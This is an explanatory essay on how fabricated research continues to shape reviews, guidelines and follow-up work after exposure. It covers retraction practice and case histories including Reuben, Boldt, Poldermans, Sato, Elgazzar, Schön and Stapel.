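# How fraudulent research keeps affecting the literature after it is exposed

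## How other work comes to depend on a fraudulent paper, and what a retraction does

The plainest form of scientific fraud is fabrication, in which a researcher reports made-up data or results. A journal that discovers it has published such a paper can retract the paper by issuing a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on it. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* reports that journals issued an average of 240 retractions a year in the 2000s and more than 1,500 a year in the following decade. Some of these retractions were for honest mistakes. By the time a notice appears, other people have often used the paper. An affected work is any paper, review, treatment guideline, thesis or project that relies on a fraudulent finding, whether or not its authors knew of the fraud.

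The number of affected works depends on how heavily a work must rely on a retracted paper to count as affected. Fu and Schneider (2020), in *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*, estimated that more than 800,000 articles directly cite a retracted paper. The estimate is rough because it seems to apply an average of 35 citations per paper, measured in biomedicine, to some 23,000 retractions across all fields. It also measures damage poorly, since an article can cite a paper without relying on its findings.

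### Four ways of depending on a paper

The weakest form of dependence is a passing citation. A paper may cite the fraudulent work as one of several examples when surveying the field in its introduction, credit it as pioneering, or mention it to disagree with it. Removing the citation would not affect the citing paper's own results.

Pooling a paper's numbers ties other work to it much more closely. In a systematic review, researchers use a stated method to search for all the studies on a question, then assess each one. Many reviewers also combine the studies' results statistically in a meta-analysis, which produces a single pooled estimate. In medicine this is often a risk ratio, the risk of some outcome among treated patients divided by the risk among untreated patients. If 10 of 100 treated patients die and 20 of 100 untreated patients die, the risk ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference.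 Reviewers report the estimate with a confidence interval, a range that shows its statistical uncertainty. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. When the interval for a risk ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with the treatment having no effect on that outcome.

When a review pools trials, a fabricated trial's invented patients count alongside the real ones. Removing the trial changes the pooled estimate by an amount that depends on the trial's weight, so the review's conclusion may well survive, but nobody can know that until someone recalculates. Fu and Schneider describe a systematic review as a "linked argument", in which all the evidence must combine to support the conclusion, so the loss of any one study is reason to re-examine the whole. They give the example of a review on vitamin K and fractures, which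 was corrected after three of its seven studies turned out to be retracted. A study that the reviewers mention but do not pool does not threaten the conclusion in this way.

A researcher may also take a paper's finding as the premise of a new experiment or a doctoral thesis. If the finding was fabricated, the damage depends on how the researcher used it. Suppose a student reads that a drug prevents cell death and spends four years testing the drug on kidney cells. The student's measurements are still accurate, but the reason for making them is gone and much of the four years has been wasted. If the student also explained the kidney results by assuming, without testing, that the drug prevents cell death, that explanation can no longer be relied on.

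Finally, a work can depend on a paper its authors never read. Clinical guidelines, which recommend how to treat patients, are usually based on systematic reviews. A guideline's authors may cite a review whose pooled estimate includes a fabricated trial without citing the trial itself. The BMJ commentary *Beyond retractions* calls this a "contamination chain" and reports that Xu and colleagues found 157 guidelines citing evidence from reviews that retracted trials had distorted. Whether a recommendation still holds once the trial is removed depends on whether the review's conclusion changes and whether the guideline's authors had other grounds for their advice.

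### Keystone citations

Fu and Schneider's framework offers a way to tell these cases apart. They define a keystone statement as one whose unreliability would threaten the argument for one of a paper's main findings, and a keystone citation as one that supports such a statement. The test is whether a main finding loses support when the citation is removed.

Fu and Schneider applied the test to an influential study of Alzheimer's disease in mice. The study's team wanted a mouse that makes human tau, a protein involved in the disease, only in the brain region where the disease begins. They crossed two existing kinds of mouse, one able to make human tau and the other able to produce proteins in the chosen region, and relied on an earlier paper for each. If either paper had been false, the offspring might not have been what the team thought they were. The team checked the offspring with an antibody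 that recognises human tau, but the evidence that the antibody works came from yet another paper. Fu and Schneider found four single citations of this direct kind, plus one cluster of three references and one citation that supported its statement only at second hand.

The cluster supported the choice of a method for measuring nerve damage. It looks safer than a single citation because two of its three papers reported experiments from independent laboratories. Fraud can remove that independence. The pain researcher Scott Reuben fabricated a long run of papers, and journals retracted 21 of his articles in 2009. A cluster drawn from such a run amounts to a single source.

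The second-hand citation, which Fu and Schneider call "pass-through" support, is harder to spot. The mouse team cited a 2006 paper for the claim that a certain protein declines early in neurodegeneration. The 2006 paper did not study that protein and only summarised other people's reports of the decline in its introduction. If one of those reports were retracted, a check of the mouse paper's reference list would not reveal it.

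A second test concerned a programming error rather than fraud, but it raised the same question of dependence. Chemists had found that a widely used set of scripts for working out molecular structures could give different results on different operating systems, and they named ten recent papers as affected. Fu and Schneider concluded that six of the ten were safe. Three of these had cited the scripts' protocol for a statistical step that came from another source, two had used only a part that ran before the faulty script, and one had mentioned it as a past success. The other four could be wrong, but they did not report enough detail for an outsider to tell. The sample was only ten papers, and one trained chemist made the judgements.

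The keystone test deliberately leaves out a study's rationale, the reason for doing it, and this omission matters a good deal for fraud. By this standard, the student with the kidney cells has a sound thesis. That seems right as a judgment of validity, but it doesn't count the lost years, which may be a large part of the harm in laboratory science. The framework also depends on explicit citations, so it cannot catch a false claim that authors repeat without a source.

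### What a retraction is

Most guidance on retraction comes from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a body that advises journal editors. Its *Retraction guidelines* (2025) describe retraction as a way to correct the literature and warn readers about unreliable findings, whether the cause is misconduct or honest error, and state that its purpose is not to punish authors. The journal's editor makes the final decision with the publisher's help, unless the editor has a conflict of interest, and authors cannot veto it. In April 2026 the editors of *Scientific Reports* retracted a review of industrial maintenance methods because some of its references, including the supposed sources of the data in one figure, did not exist. The *Retraction Note* (2026) on the article by Hamasha, Bani-Irshid and colleagues records that two of the authors disagreed with the retraction.

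An editor can also issue a correction or an expression of concern, both milder than a retraction. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*, a retraction requires clear evidence, while a correction is for a small error that leaves the conclusions intact and has no link to misconduct. An expression of concern warns readers that a paper may be unreliable while the matter is unresolved, for instance because a university is still investigating or has declined to investigate. The editor may later withdraw it or replace it with a correction or retraction, but Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* notes that it can also remain in place permanently.

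The notice then has to reach readers, most of whom do not find papers through the journal's own pages. COPE wants notices to be free to read and to explain what was wrong, though its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that some give no reason. Publishers also need to record the retraction in the paper's metadata, the machine-readable description that databases and search services exchange. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from the American standards body NISO, sets out how publishers should do this and how those services should pass the information on and display it. If any of these steps fails, some readers will see no sign that the paper was retracted. *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger et al., 2022) describes a paper in the journal *Science* that was retracted in 2007. Fifteen years later, the medical database PubMed and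 the downloadable file both marked it as retracted, but the journal's own web page did not.

Better notices would not help authors who cited the paper before any notice appeared. Shi and Yu (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers in English Wikipedia and found that editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction.

Even a perfectly delivered retraction notice changes the status of only one paper and leaves the works that relied on it unchanged. Meta-analyses keep their pooled estimates, guidelines keep their recommendations, and theses stay on library shelves until somebody decides to look at them again. COPE counts reliance on retracted material as a ground for retracting a systematic review or meta-analysis, but that takes a fresh decision, often by the editor of a different journal. In June 2026, Cochrane, which produces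 systematic reviews of health evidence, announced new steps for this situation. It now adds an editorial note to a published review that includes a study with an associated retraction, telling readers that it is assessing the effect on the conclusions. Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine the impact of a study/studies* explains that even careful reviewers need a procedure because thorough searches, which generally keep out studies with an existing retraction, offer no protection against a retraction that comes after the review.

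### Three successive delays

Between the appearance of a fraudulent paper and the repair of the work that relied on it lie three separate waits.

Until a fraudulent paper comes under suspicion, only the fraudster has reason to doubt it, so researchers who build on it before then are doing what they should.

Between the first suspicion and the retraction, most readers do not know of the problem unless the editor publishes an expression of concern. This takes time partly because editors wait for a university to decide whether anyone is guilty. *Corrections and Retractions* (2026), from the US National Academies, recommends keeping the editor's inquiry separate from the university's, since an editor can judge whether a paper is reliable without settling who meant to deceive. It also calls for most editorial reviews to be finished within 25 weeks.

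Once a paper is retracted, the problem is public, but the papers that relied on it remain unchanged until they are corrected. There is no deadline for this, because a retraction by itself does not oblige anyone to revisit those papers. Meanwhile, new work can build on them, so the number of papers that need rechecking may keep growing after the retraction.

Studies often measure the first two waits as one. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (Wen Lele, 2026), a Chinese news report on the National Academies' findings, says that retraction typically comes about 2.4 years after publication, but that journals do not usually disclose when they first learned of a problem. A long interval may therefore reflect a well-hidden fraud or a slow editor, and readers cannot tell which from the dates alone.

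### Two confusions in the evidence

Much of the effect of fraud has to be inferred from studies of retracted papers, although some retracted papers are not fraudulent and some fraudulent papers are never retracted. Sharma and Khurana (2025), in *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications*, sorted 26,528 retracted papers by recorded reason. They classed 4,924 as plagiarism or duplication and 6,420 as fake or otherwise doubtful peer review, together about 43%. Some of these papers may also contain invented data, but the recorded reasons do not establish it, and a plagiarised result can be true. Retraction does not prove a finding false, either. Van der Vet and Nijveen (2016), in *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, followed a *Nature* paper on cell death that was retracted in 2014, when several groups reported that they could not reproduce it. Two later papers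 by unconnected authors suggest that its results were not flawed.

Some frauds are never detected, and some papers under strong suspicion only ever receive an expression of concern. A sample of retracted papers therefore misses an unknown number of fraudulent ones, as well as including many that are not fraudulent.

Post-retraction citations, which appear in works published after the cited paper was retracted, are easy to count, but not all of them are mistakes. Some authors cite a retracted paper because it is a famous fraud. *Some Insights into the Factors Influencing Continuous Citation of Retracted Scientific Papers* (Tang, 2023) compared several cases. Of 31 post-retraction citations of a paper on stereotyping by the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, 15 involved the words "fraud" or "misconduct". Only 4 of 118 did for a paper on microplastics and fish larvae, whose retraction also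 involved fabrication or falsification.

To tell whether a citation criticises a paper or relies on it, one has to read the citation context, meaning the sentences around the citation. In biomedicine, these sentences rarely acknowledge the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) found an acknowledgement in 5.4% of 13,252 post-retraction citation contexts. Even a critical sentence may have nothing to do with the retraction. *Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) found only one negative citation of a retracted paper on analysing brain scans, in which the citing researchers claimed only that their own method worked better.

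## Case histories from medicine: how fabricated trials changed reviews and treatment

The aftermath of fraud is best documented in medicine, because anyone can search published reviews and guidelines for a suspect trial and often recalculate the results without it. Researchers made checks of this kind after five scandals that broke between 2009 and 2021, and their findings differ more than the notoriety of the frauds would suggest.

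### Scott Reuben: pain relief after surgery

Scott Reuben, an anaesthetist in Massachusetts, fabricated trials, several of which tested multimodal analgesia, the practice of combining different kinds of painkiller around an operation. Kale, Marcus and Oransky (2026) write in *Punishing Misconduct* that some of his published results were entirely made up. When this became public in 2009, Science News' *Ouch! Way worse than plagiarism* carried a warning that the fraud "compromises every meta-analysis, editorial, systematic review of analgesic trials" that had cited him.

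Marret, Elia and colleagues investigated that fear within the year in *Susceptibility to fraud in systematic reviews* (2009). They found 25 systematic reviews that cited Reuben's reports. Five mentioned his work without using it, six considered his trials but excluded them, and 14 included his data.

Six of the 14 were meta-analyses, so Marret's team could remove Reuben's patients and see whether any result gained or lost statistical significance. One of the six would have reached a different conclusion without them. Within the six, the team looked at 30 subgroup analyses that included his data. Removing his patients never made a difference when they were less than 30% of the total.

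The other eight reviews summarised the trials in words. Marret and colleagues all agreed that the conclusion of one would certainly have been different without Reuben's trials, but they disagreed about four others. This is understandable, because a reviewer who weighs the evidence by judgement leaves no record of how much one impressive trial influenced the conclusion.

The 30% figure is weak evidence for a safe limit because it is based on only six meta-analyses of one man's trials. It also depends on whether results remained statistically significant, which is a coarse test because an estimate can shrink a good deal without losing significance.

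There is little evidence of how much Reuben's fraud affected treatment. Science-Based Medicine wrote at the time that few academic anaesthetists could claim to have influenced practice as much as he had. Kale and colleagues later wrote that the downstream effects of his fraud are believed to be negligible. Neither statement is based on a count of what anaesthetists prescribed before and after 2009.

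### Joachim Boldt: hydroxyethyl starch

Hydroxyethyl starch is a colloid, a fluid containing large molecules meant to stay in the bloodstream, which doctors infuse to restore a patient's blood volume. The cheaper alternative is a salt solution, or crystalloid. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist with more than 300 papers, was a prominent advocate of using colloids during surgery. By March 2026 journals had retracted 236 of his papers, the most for any scientist according to Kale and colleagues.

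The first complaint against most of these papers was that Boldt had no ethical approval for the research, but the misconduct also included fabricated data. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination's *Hydroxyethyl starch more harm than good* lists among its sources a joint statement by journal editors on the ethical approval issue, dated 12 March 2011.

His findings had shaped guidelines on fluid replacement in many countries. In February 2013, Healio (2013) quoted researchers as saying that "all major systematic reviews and clinical guidelines" were being revised because of him.

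*Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury* (Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues, 2013) pooled 38 trials comparing the starch with other fluids in critically ill patients. With seven of Boldt's trials included, the risk ratio for death was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.14) among 10,880 patients. Excluding those trials raised it to 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17).

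Removing Boldt's seven trials hardly changed the estimate, but it was enough to move the result across the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trials had only 590 patients, about 5% of the total, which is far below the 30% at which Reuben's data began to matter. Such a small share made a difference because the result was already at the threshold. How much fabricated data it takes to change a meta-analysis's conclusion depends on how close that conclusion already is to changing.

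In this analysis, the starch looked slightly worse than the alternatives even with Boldt's trials included, so his data had not made a harmful fluid look beneficial. Removing his trials strengthened the case against the starch. The remaining trials also showed more kidney failure (risk ratio 1.27) and more use of dialysis and similar treatment (1.32) among patients who received it.

Zarychanski and colleagues write that journals had retracted the "subsequent research" of the investigator who ran the seven trials. They excluded the trials because of who ran them, without relying on a retraction notice for each one. That seems prudent, although it also excludes any honest early work.

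Reviewers caught up fairly quickly. In 2012, Cochrane published a version of its review comparing colloids with crystalloids. The *JAMA* analysis came out nearly two years after the editors' statement, while the guidelines were still being rewritten.

### Don Poldermans: beta-blockers before surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure, so giving them before an operation might prevent heart attacks during or after it. Don Poldermans, a cardiologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led a series of Dutch trials called DECREASE, which seemed to show that the drugs also saved lives.

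Investigators at Erasmus concluded that the data for the DECREASE VI trial were fictitious. For DECREASE IV, they found that key outcome data were missing and that the committee said to have judged the outcomes did not exist. They did not examine DECREASE I, published in 1999, because their remit went back only ten years. This omission matters because DECREASE I and DECREASE IV were the two trials in the series that bore on deaths after surgery. No one has established whether DECREASE I was fabricated or sound.

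A 2009 guideline from the European Society of Cardiology recommended starting beta-blockers before surgery for several groups of patients. According to The BMJ's *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*, the guideline relied heavily on results from Poldermans, who had chaired the committee that wrote it. The American guideline also endorsed the treatment for some patients.

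In 2013 a group at Imperial College London, including the cardiologist Darrel Francis, excluded the two DECREASE trials and pooled the remaining nine, with 10,529 patients. Patients who started a beta-blocker were 27% more likely to die within about a month than those given a placebo (risk ratio 1.27, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.60). In the DECREASE trials, patients given a beta-blocker had a lower risk of death (risk ratio 0.42), but the confidence interval, 0.15 to 1.23, included no effect.

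When the DECREASE trials were combined with the other trials, beta-blockers appeared to have no effect on deaths. The guideline committee could then concentrate on non-fatal heart attacks, which beta-blockers do reduce. Without the DECREASE trials, the drugs still appeared to prevent heart attacks, but also to cause more strokes, more dangerously low blood pressure and more deaths.

Defenders of the treatment reasonably objected that most of the evidence of harm came from one very large trial, POISE, in which doctors gave the first dose only hours before surgery. In DECREASE I, treatment could begin weeks ahead, giving doctors time to adjust the dose. *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery*, a December 2014 evidence review for the American guideline, reports a risk ratio for cardiovascular death of 0.17 in the DECREASE trials and 1.25 in the others, although the confidence interval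 for the others, 0.92 to 1.71, included 1. The contrast remained when the reviewers left out POISE.

The same reviewers concluded that starting a beta-blocker a day or less before surgery increases deaths. Without the suspect DECREASE trials, they found too little evidence to judge how starting it two or more days before surgery affects deaths, so only a new trial could answer that question.

The guideline bodies were slow to respond. Poldermans's work came under scrutiny at the end of 2011, but neither the European nor the American guideline had been withdrawn when the Imperial analysis appeared. Cole and Francis (2014) were still complaining in August of that year about the pace of change in Europe, and asked for a way for guideline experts to amend a recommendation quickly.

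Some of the journals issued notices about Poldermans's papers instead of retracting them. Knight Science Journalism's *Forbes blames N.E. Journal for failure to retract Dutch cardiology studies* reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* kept two of the papers and added an editor's note pointing readers to the Dutch investigation, which had found discrepancies but no hard evidence of falsified data. The editors of the *European Heart Journal* listed his papers in an expression of concern and deliberately gave no verdict on them. A reviewer who checks a reference list only for retractions would miss papers like these.

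### Yoshihiro Sato: preventing fractures

Between 1997 and 2011, Yoshihiro Sato and his colleagues in Japan reported a series of trials in which vitamins or bone drugs prevented hip fractures, mostly in older people with stroke, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease. *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers* (Avenell, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) counts 33 suspect trials from the group. Journals had retracted 27 of them by May 2019, for reasons that included fabrication, plagiarism and unresolved doubts about the data.

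Avenell's team chose 12 of the trials, those with hip-fracture results in higher-ranking journals, then searched for every review, guideline or later trial that had cited them and found 68. Of these, 32 were reviews and guidelines that had drawn on the trials. The team judged that removing Sato's trials would probably change the findings of 13 and probably not change those of 11. They could not tell for the other eight, in some cases because the published data were too sparse to recalculate the results.

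Vitamin K is the clearest example of fabricated trials reaching a guideline through a review. Cockayne and colleagues published the review in 2006 and later corrected it, and Fu and Schneider used it as their example of a linked argument. The pooled odds ratio for hip fracture was 0.23, with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.47, which would be a remarkable benefit for a vitamin. When an outcome is rare, an odds ratio is close to a risk ratio. Without the Sato trials, the odds ratio was 0.30, but the interval was 0.05 to 1.74, so the remaining data were compatible with either a large benefit or real harm.

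Cockayne's group had reported this second result in the original paper. They repeated the analysis without the Sato trials because those trials came from a single centre and enrolled patients at unusually high risk, and they wrote their conclusions with some caution. But the 2011 Japanese osteoporosis guideline cited the review as its only evidence that vitamin K prevents fractures, and left out the caveat.

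A 2007 review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cited three Sato trials as its only evidence that a daily 2.5 mg dose of risedronate, a drug that slows bone loss, prevents hip fractures. Regulators had approved that dose in Japan but never in the United States. The American College of Physicians then wrote a guideline linked to the review, citing four Sato trials to support the class of drugs that includes risedronate for people prone to falls. When the agency updated its review in 2012, it found no trials of the 2.5 mg dose by anyone else.

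Sato's results also influenced which experiments other people ran. Avenell and colleagues identified eight randomised trials, with 5,154 participants in total, that were justified partly by his findings. By far the largest gave 2,919 older people either vitamin B12 and folate or a placebo for two years. Beforehand, its researchers had contrasted Sato's striking result in stroke patients with two earlier trials that found no benefit. The new trial found no effect on fractures. The researchers had other reasons for running it, so it would be unfair to count all of that effort as waste.

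Sato's fraud may also have deterred other researchers from running real trials. Avenell's team could find no trial of bisphosphonates, the class that includes risedronate, run by another group in patients with stroke, Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease. Researchers and funders may have thought that Sato had settled the matter, in which case the fraud's greatest harm can't be measured by counting citations.

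Other groups had voiced doubts about Sato's work between 2004 and 2007, but the retractions did not begin until 2016. In the meantime, reviewers working on four systematic reviews considered his trials but excluded them, mostly because of concerns about the data. By November 2018, only one of the 68 citing works showed any sign of reassessment: Cockayne's review, which was corrected that year, twelve years after publication. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues later tested how authors and editors respond to a direct warning.

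### The Elgazzar preprint: ivermectin for Covid-19

The most recent case moved much faster. In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and his colleagues posted a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, on the website Research Square. It described a randomised trial in which ivermectin, a cheap drug against parasites, appeared to help Covid-19 patients. CodeBlue's *Huge Study Claiming Ivermectin Effective Against Covid-19 Retracted Amid Fraud, Plagiarism Concerns* (2021) credits Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, as one of the first to spot the problems. The records of about 79 patients, for example, were nearly identical to those of other patients.

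By then the preprint was part of several meta-analyses. The best known came from a team led by Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool. Paul Sax, the editor who published the meta-analysis, recalls in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022) that the first version he heard Hill present gave a risk ratio for death of 0.17, an 83% reduction. After peer review and the addition of more trials, the reduction was 56%. The researchers behind the largest trial had repeatedly assured Hill that their data were sound.

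The journal published the paper on 6 July 2021, and Research Square withdrew the preprint about a week later. According to Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021), the journal posted an expression of concern in August, and Hill's team agreed to retract the paper and submit a new version.

The revised version of *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (Hill, Garratt and colleagues, 2021) gives a risk ratio for death of 0.90, with an interval of 0.57 to 1.42. That is a 10% reduction in deaths, down from 56% in the original version. Hill's team had removed the Elgazzar preprint, but they had also removed a Lebanese study with duplicated patients and, from the main analysis, trials at high risk of bias, whose design or conduct could have distorted the result. The change therefore cannot all be attributed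 to one fraud.

In January 2022, Hill and two co-authors separated the trials by quality. *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022) reports a risk ratio for death of 0.08 in the potentially fraudulent study and 0.96 in the trials at low risk of bias. They attributed the earlier survival benefit largely to poor-quality studies, of which the Elgazzar trial was the most extreme. A later meta-analysis, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, supports their conclusion. It found risk ratios for death of 0.94 in hospital patients and 0.88 in outpatients, with 1 well inside both intervals.

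Research on preventing infection had a similar weakness. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) found only four randomised trials to pool. One was potentially fraudulent and two were at high risk of bias.

The full reanalysis came six months after the withdrawal, which is quick compared with the other four cases. Even so, some reviewers didn't know about the withdrawal. Cruciani explains in *Correction* that his team submitted a review containing the preprint in August 2021, unaware that Research Square had withdrawn it the month before.

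Official guidelines barely changed, because they had never adopted the drug. Experts advising the World Health Organization had pooled 16 trials and found fewer deaths with ivermectin, but they rated the evidence as low or very low quality, and the organisation recommended the drug only within clinical trials. The American treatment guidelines also advised against its use when Hill first presented his results. But politicians and campaigners circulated the preprint widely among the public, and revising a guideline does not reach people who were persuaded that way.

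### Estimates of deaths

Researchers can calculate from published data how much a fabricated trial changed a pooled risk ratio. Turning that change into a number of deaths also requires knowing how many patients received the treatment because of the fraud and what they would have received otherwise. Both are mostly guesswork, so the published estimates of deaths are uncertain.

Kale and colleagues, writing about Boldt, repeat an estimate that inappropriate use of colloids caused 200 to 300 deaths a year in the United Kingdom. This estimate covers deaths from the practice, but doesn't show how many of those patients would have received a different fluid if Boldt had never published.

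The estimates for beta-blockers are much larger and more contested. Francis's group calculated that following the European guideline might cause up to 10,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom. They started with the roughly 47,000 deaths a year that occur within 30 days of the kinds of operation the guideline covered. If beta-blockers raise the risk of death by 27%, withholding them from everyone who would have received them lowers it by 21%, and 21% of 47,000 is about 10,000.

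The arithmetic is correct, but the result is an upper limit because it assumes that doctors were starting the drug in all these patients. It is also very uncertain, since using the ends of the confidence interval instead of the central estimate gives a range from about 500 deaths to more than 17,000. Francis himself told Journal Watch (2013) that there was no reliable way to assess the true extent of the damage.

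In January 2014 he and Graham Cole published an article in the *European Heart Journal* that put the toll across Europe at about 800,000 deaths over five years. The journal took the article off its website within 48 hours. Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014) notes that the headline stayed up with no explanation. The following month the European Society of Cardiology's *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014) described this as a retraction "for proper peer reviewing and revision". The figure depends on every assumption in the British estimate and on others about how doctors in many countries behaved. It is therefore best left out of any account of the fraud's known effects, though the withdrawal does not show that it was wrong.

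Avenell and colleagues gave no figure for the effect of Sato's trials on patients because, they wrote, they could not establish it directly. That is probably the most defensible position in all five cases.

### How far five notorious cases can be generalised

The documents show how an invented result can reach a treatment recommendation. For vitamin K, they identify the trials, the review that pooled them and the national guideline that relied on the review. This chain is evidence against the view that the scientific literature dilutes fraud until it is harmless. However, none of the cases has evidence linking the guideline to what doctors prescribed.

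These cases don't show how often this happens. People recalculated these reviews because the frauds were famous, partly because the researchers responsible were prolific and influential. Avenell's team also chose the 12 Sato trials most likely to have had an impact, so its 13 altered findings out of 32 are not a general rate. A researcher who fabricates one modest trial may never prompt anyone to look. Large samples of retracted trials, chosen without regard to fame, are a better guide to frequency.

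Even among notorious frauds, how much a researcher fabricated is a poor predictor of the damage done. Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who studied nausea after surgery, fabricated more than Sato did. A commission examined 212 of his papers and found invented data in 172. Yet Avenell and colleagues note that his effect on treatment appears to have been small, because many other researchers had published on the same question. Sato studied patients whom hardly anyone else was studying, and his trials were the only evidence for some of the recommendations.

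## Case histories from the laboratory: follow-up research and doctoral theses built on fraud

In laboratory science, much of the harm from a fraud lies in the work other people attempt because of it, and few of those attempts leave a published record. A doctoral student might spend two years trying to build a device that could never have worked. Reviewers can remove a fabricated trial from a meta-analysis and recalculate the result, but nobody can recover the student's time. Three famous cases, from physics, psychology and Alzheimer's research, have prompted large claims about wasted effort, but the evidence for how much was wasted is thin in all three.

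### Jan Hendrik Schön: organic electronics

Between 2000 and 2002 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported that he had made carbon-based crystals and plastics behave as lasers, single-molecule transistors and superconductors, which carry current without resistance. A committee investigated 24 allegations against him and found misconduct in 16. Bell Labs fired him in September 2002. It also withdrew six US patent applications that relied on his findings, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002).

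Many of Schön's claims involved a field-effect transistor, in which a voltage on an electrode called the gate draws electric charge into a thin layer of another material across an insulating film. The stronger the electric field the film can withstand, the more charge can collect. Schön claimed that even a plastic would superconduct with enough charge. Natelson (2018), in *Looking back on the Schön affair*, calculates that silicon dioxide, a standard insulator, allows at most about 2 × 10¹³ charges per square centimetre. Schön reported superconductivity in a plastic called P3HT at 2.6 × 10¹⁴, more than ten times as many. He said he had achieved this with an aluminium oxide film, which he made on a machine in his old laboratory in Germany.

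The film helps explain why the fraud took up so much of other people's time. A group that saw no superconductivity had not refuted Schön, because it had not reached the charge densities at which he claimed to see it, and it could always conclude that it needed a better film. Physics Today describes physicists poring over an unpublished paper in which Schön explained his technique. His films supposedly withstood 23 million volts per centimetre on average, while researchers trying to reproduce them, such as Arthur Ramirez at Los Alamos, reached about 15 million. The committee later judged that Schön would have needed 5,000 measurements to get data as precise as the paper's.

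Douglas Natelson, who had been a junior researcher at Bell Labs, started his own laboratory at Rice University in Houston in 2000. At first he was wary of Schön's line of work because it required both very pure crystals and the remarkable film. In March 2001, Schön reported superconductivity in P3HT, which anyone could buy, so the film was the only remaining obstacle. Natelson approached two specialists about making it and wrote to Schön, who sent a friendly reply with technical details that now appear to be invented. A new doctoral student, Behrang Hamadani, spent much of that summer and autumn making P3HT transistors with Natelson. In November, Natelson sent a grant proposal on the subject to the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

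At a conference in March 2002, Bertram Batlogg, Schön's senior co-author, told Natelson that he was making good progress and would soon succeed. (The committee cleared Batlogg and the other co-authors of misconduct.) Natelson also heard that an acquaintance had come close to reproducing the film, and asked him to coat some samples. The acquaintance wanted the consent of a prize-winning professor who was already waiting for coated samples, and the professor refused. The acquaintance turned out to be mistaken about the film, and within two months Schön's claims had collapsed.

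Natelson writes that Hamadani "really didn't lose much time", since the two of them had to learn how to make organic transistors anyway, and they went on to do work Natelson is proud of on how charge enters these materials. In *Looking back at the Schön scandal* (2018), the blog post that introduces his account, he blames any errors on "middle-aged memory". The account is also only his own recollection, and a supervisor may not be the best judge of what a student lost.

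Other physicists took a darker view. In a review of *Plastic Fantastic*, the science journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich's book about the scandal, Sarachik (2009) says the deception did enormous harm to the people who tried to replicate the results. She thought it was worst for graduate students and postdocs, who lost time at a crucial point in their careers. Sarachik worked close to the field and was president of the American Physical Society in the year after the scandal, so she was well placed to judge, but she gives no figures.

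*Lessons from Schon* (2009), an Institute of Physics press release about extracts from Reich's book, puts the damage at "at least a dozen labs" and "millions of dollars" of US government research money, but doesn't show how either figure was calculated. It also quotes Reich on would-be replicators in "dozens of labs", which could be several times as many. Reich interviewed 125 scientists and editors, so she was in a good position to judge. But the historian David Kaiser, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2009), complained that her endnotes cite almost only published material, so readers cannot trace much of what she learned from the interviews.

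The dollar figure is plausible. If, for example, a dozen laboratories had each spent $200,000, the total would be $2.4 million. Nobody seems to have published what any of the laboratories actually spent, or estimated how many student years were lost.

The number of laboratories affected depends on what one counts. Farrar (2002), in *For whom the Bell tolls?*, reported while the inquiry was still under way that many scientists, particularly in Japan and the United States, had tried and failed to reproduce Schön's results. His three British examples are harder to classify, and a strict count might exclude them all. John Singleton at Oxford tried and failed to obtain a Bell Labs device to test. Richard Jones's department at Sheffield debated whether to attempt a replication. Peter Beton at Nottingham took an alternative approach inspired by Schön's results.

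Physicists have since achieved some of the results Schön made up, using other methods. They have reached charge densities like those he claimed by using ionic liquids and gels in place of a solid film. Natelson reports that this has produced superconductivity in several materials, though not in the organic crystals Schön wrote about.

### Diederik Stapel: social psychology

After Diederik Stapel's fraud came to light in September 2011, the universities of Amsterdam, Groningen and Tilburg, where he had worked, each set up a committee to examine his research. The University of Groningen's *Diederik Stapel Report* (2011) gives the committees' first count, announced that October, as at least 30 articles with fictitious data. The final count a year later was 55 publications. Anyone who relied on the first count to check a reference list could have missed many of them.

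In *Flawed science*, Levelt, Drenth and Noort (2012) set out the joint findings of the three committees they chaired, which had examined all 137 of Stapel's publications. They summarised the results in a letter to *The Psychologist*. Besides the 55 fraudulent publications, the committees found serious evidence of fraud in ten more. Ten doctoral theses that Stapel supervised were also at least partly fraudulent. The letter mentions 18 committees that had examined his doctoral students, which suggests that more than half of the theses he supervised contained fabricated data.

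Stapel's doctoral students were victims of his fraud. *Levelt* (2012), a report in Tilburg University's newspaper Univers, states that none of the doctoral students or co-authors took a direct part in it. Groningen's rector said that Stapel had deliberately betrayed their trust.

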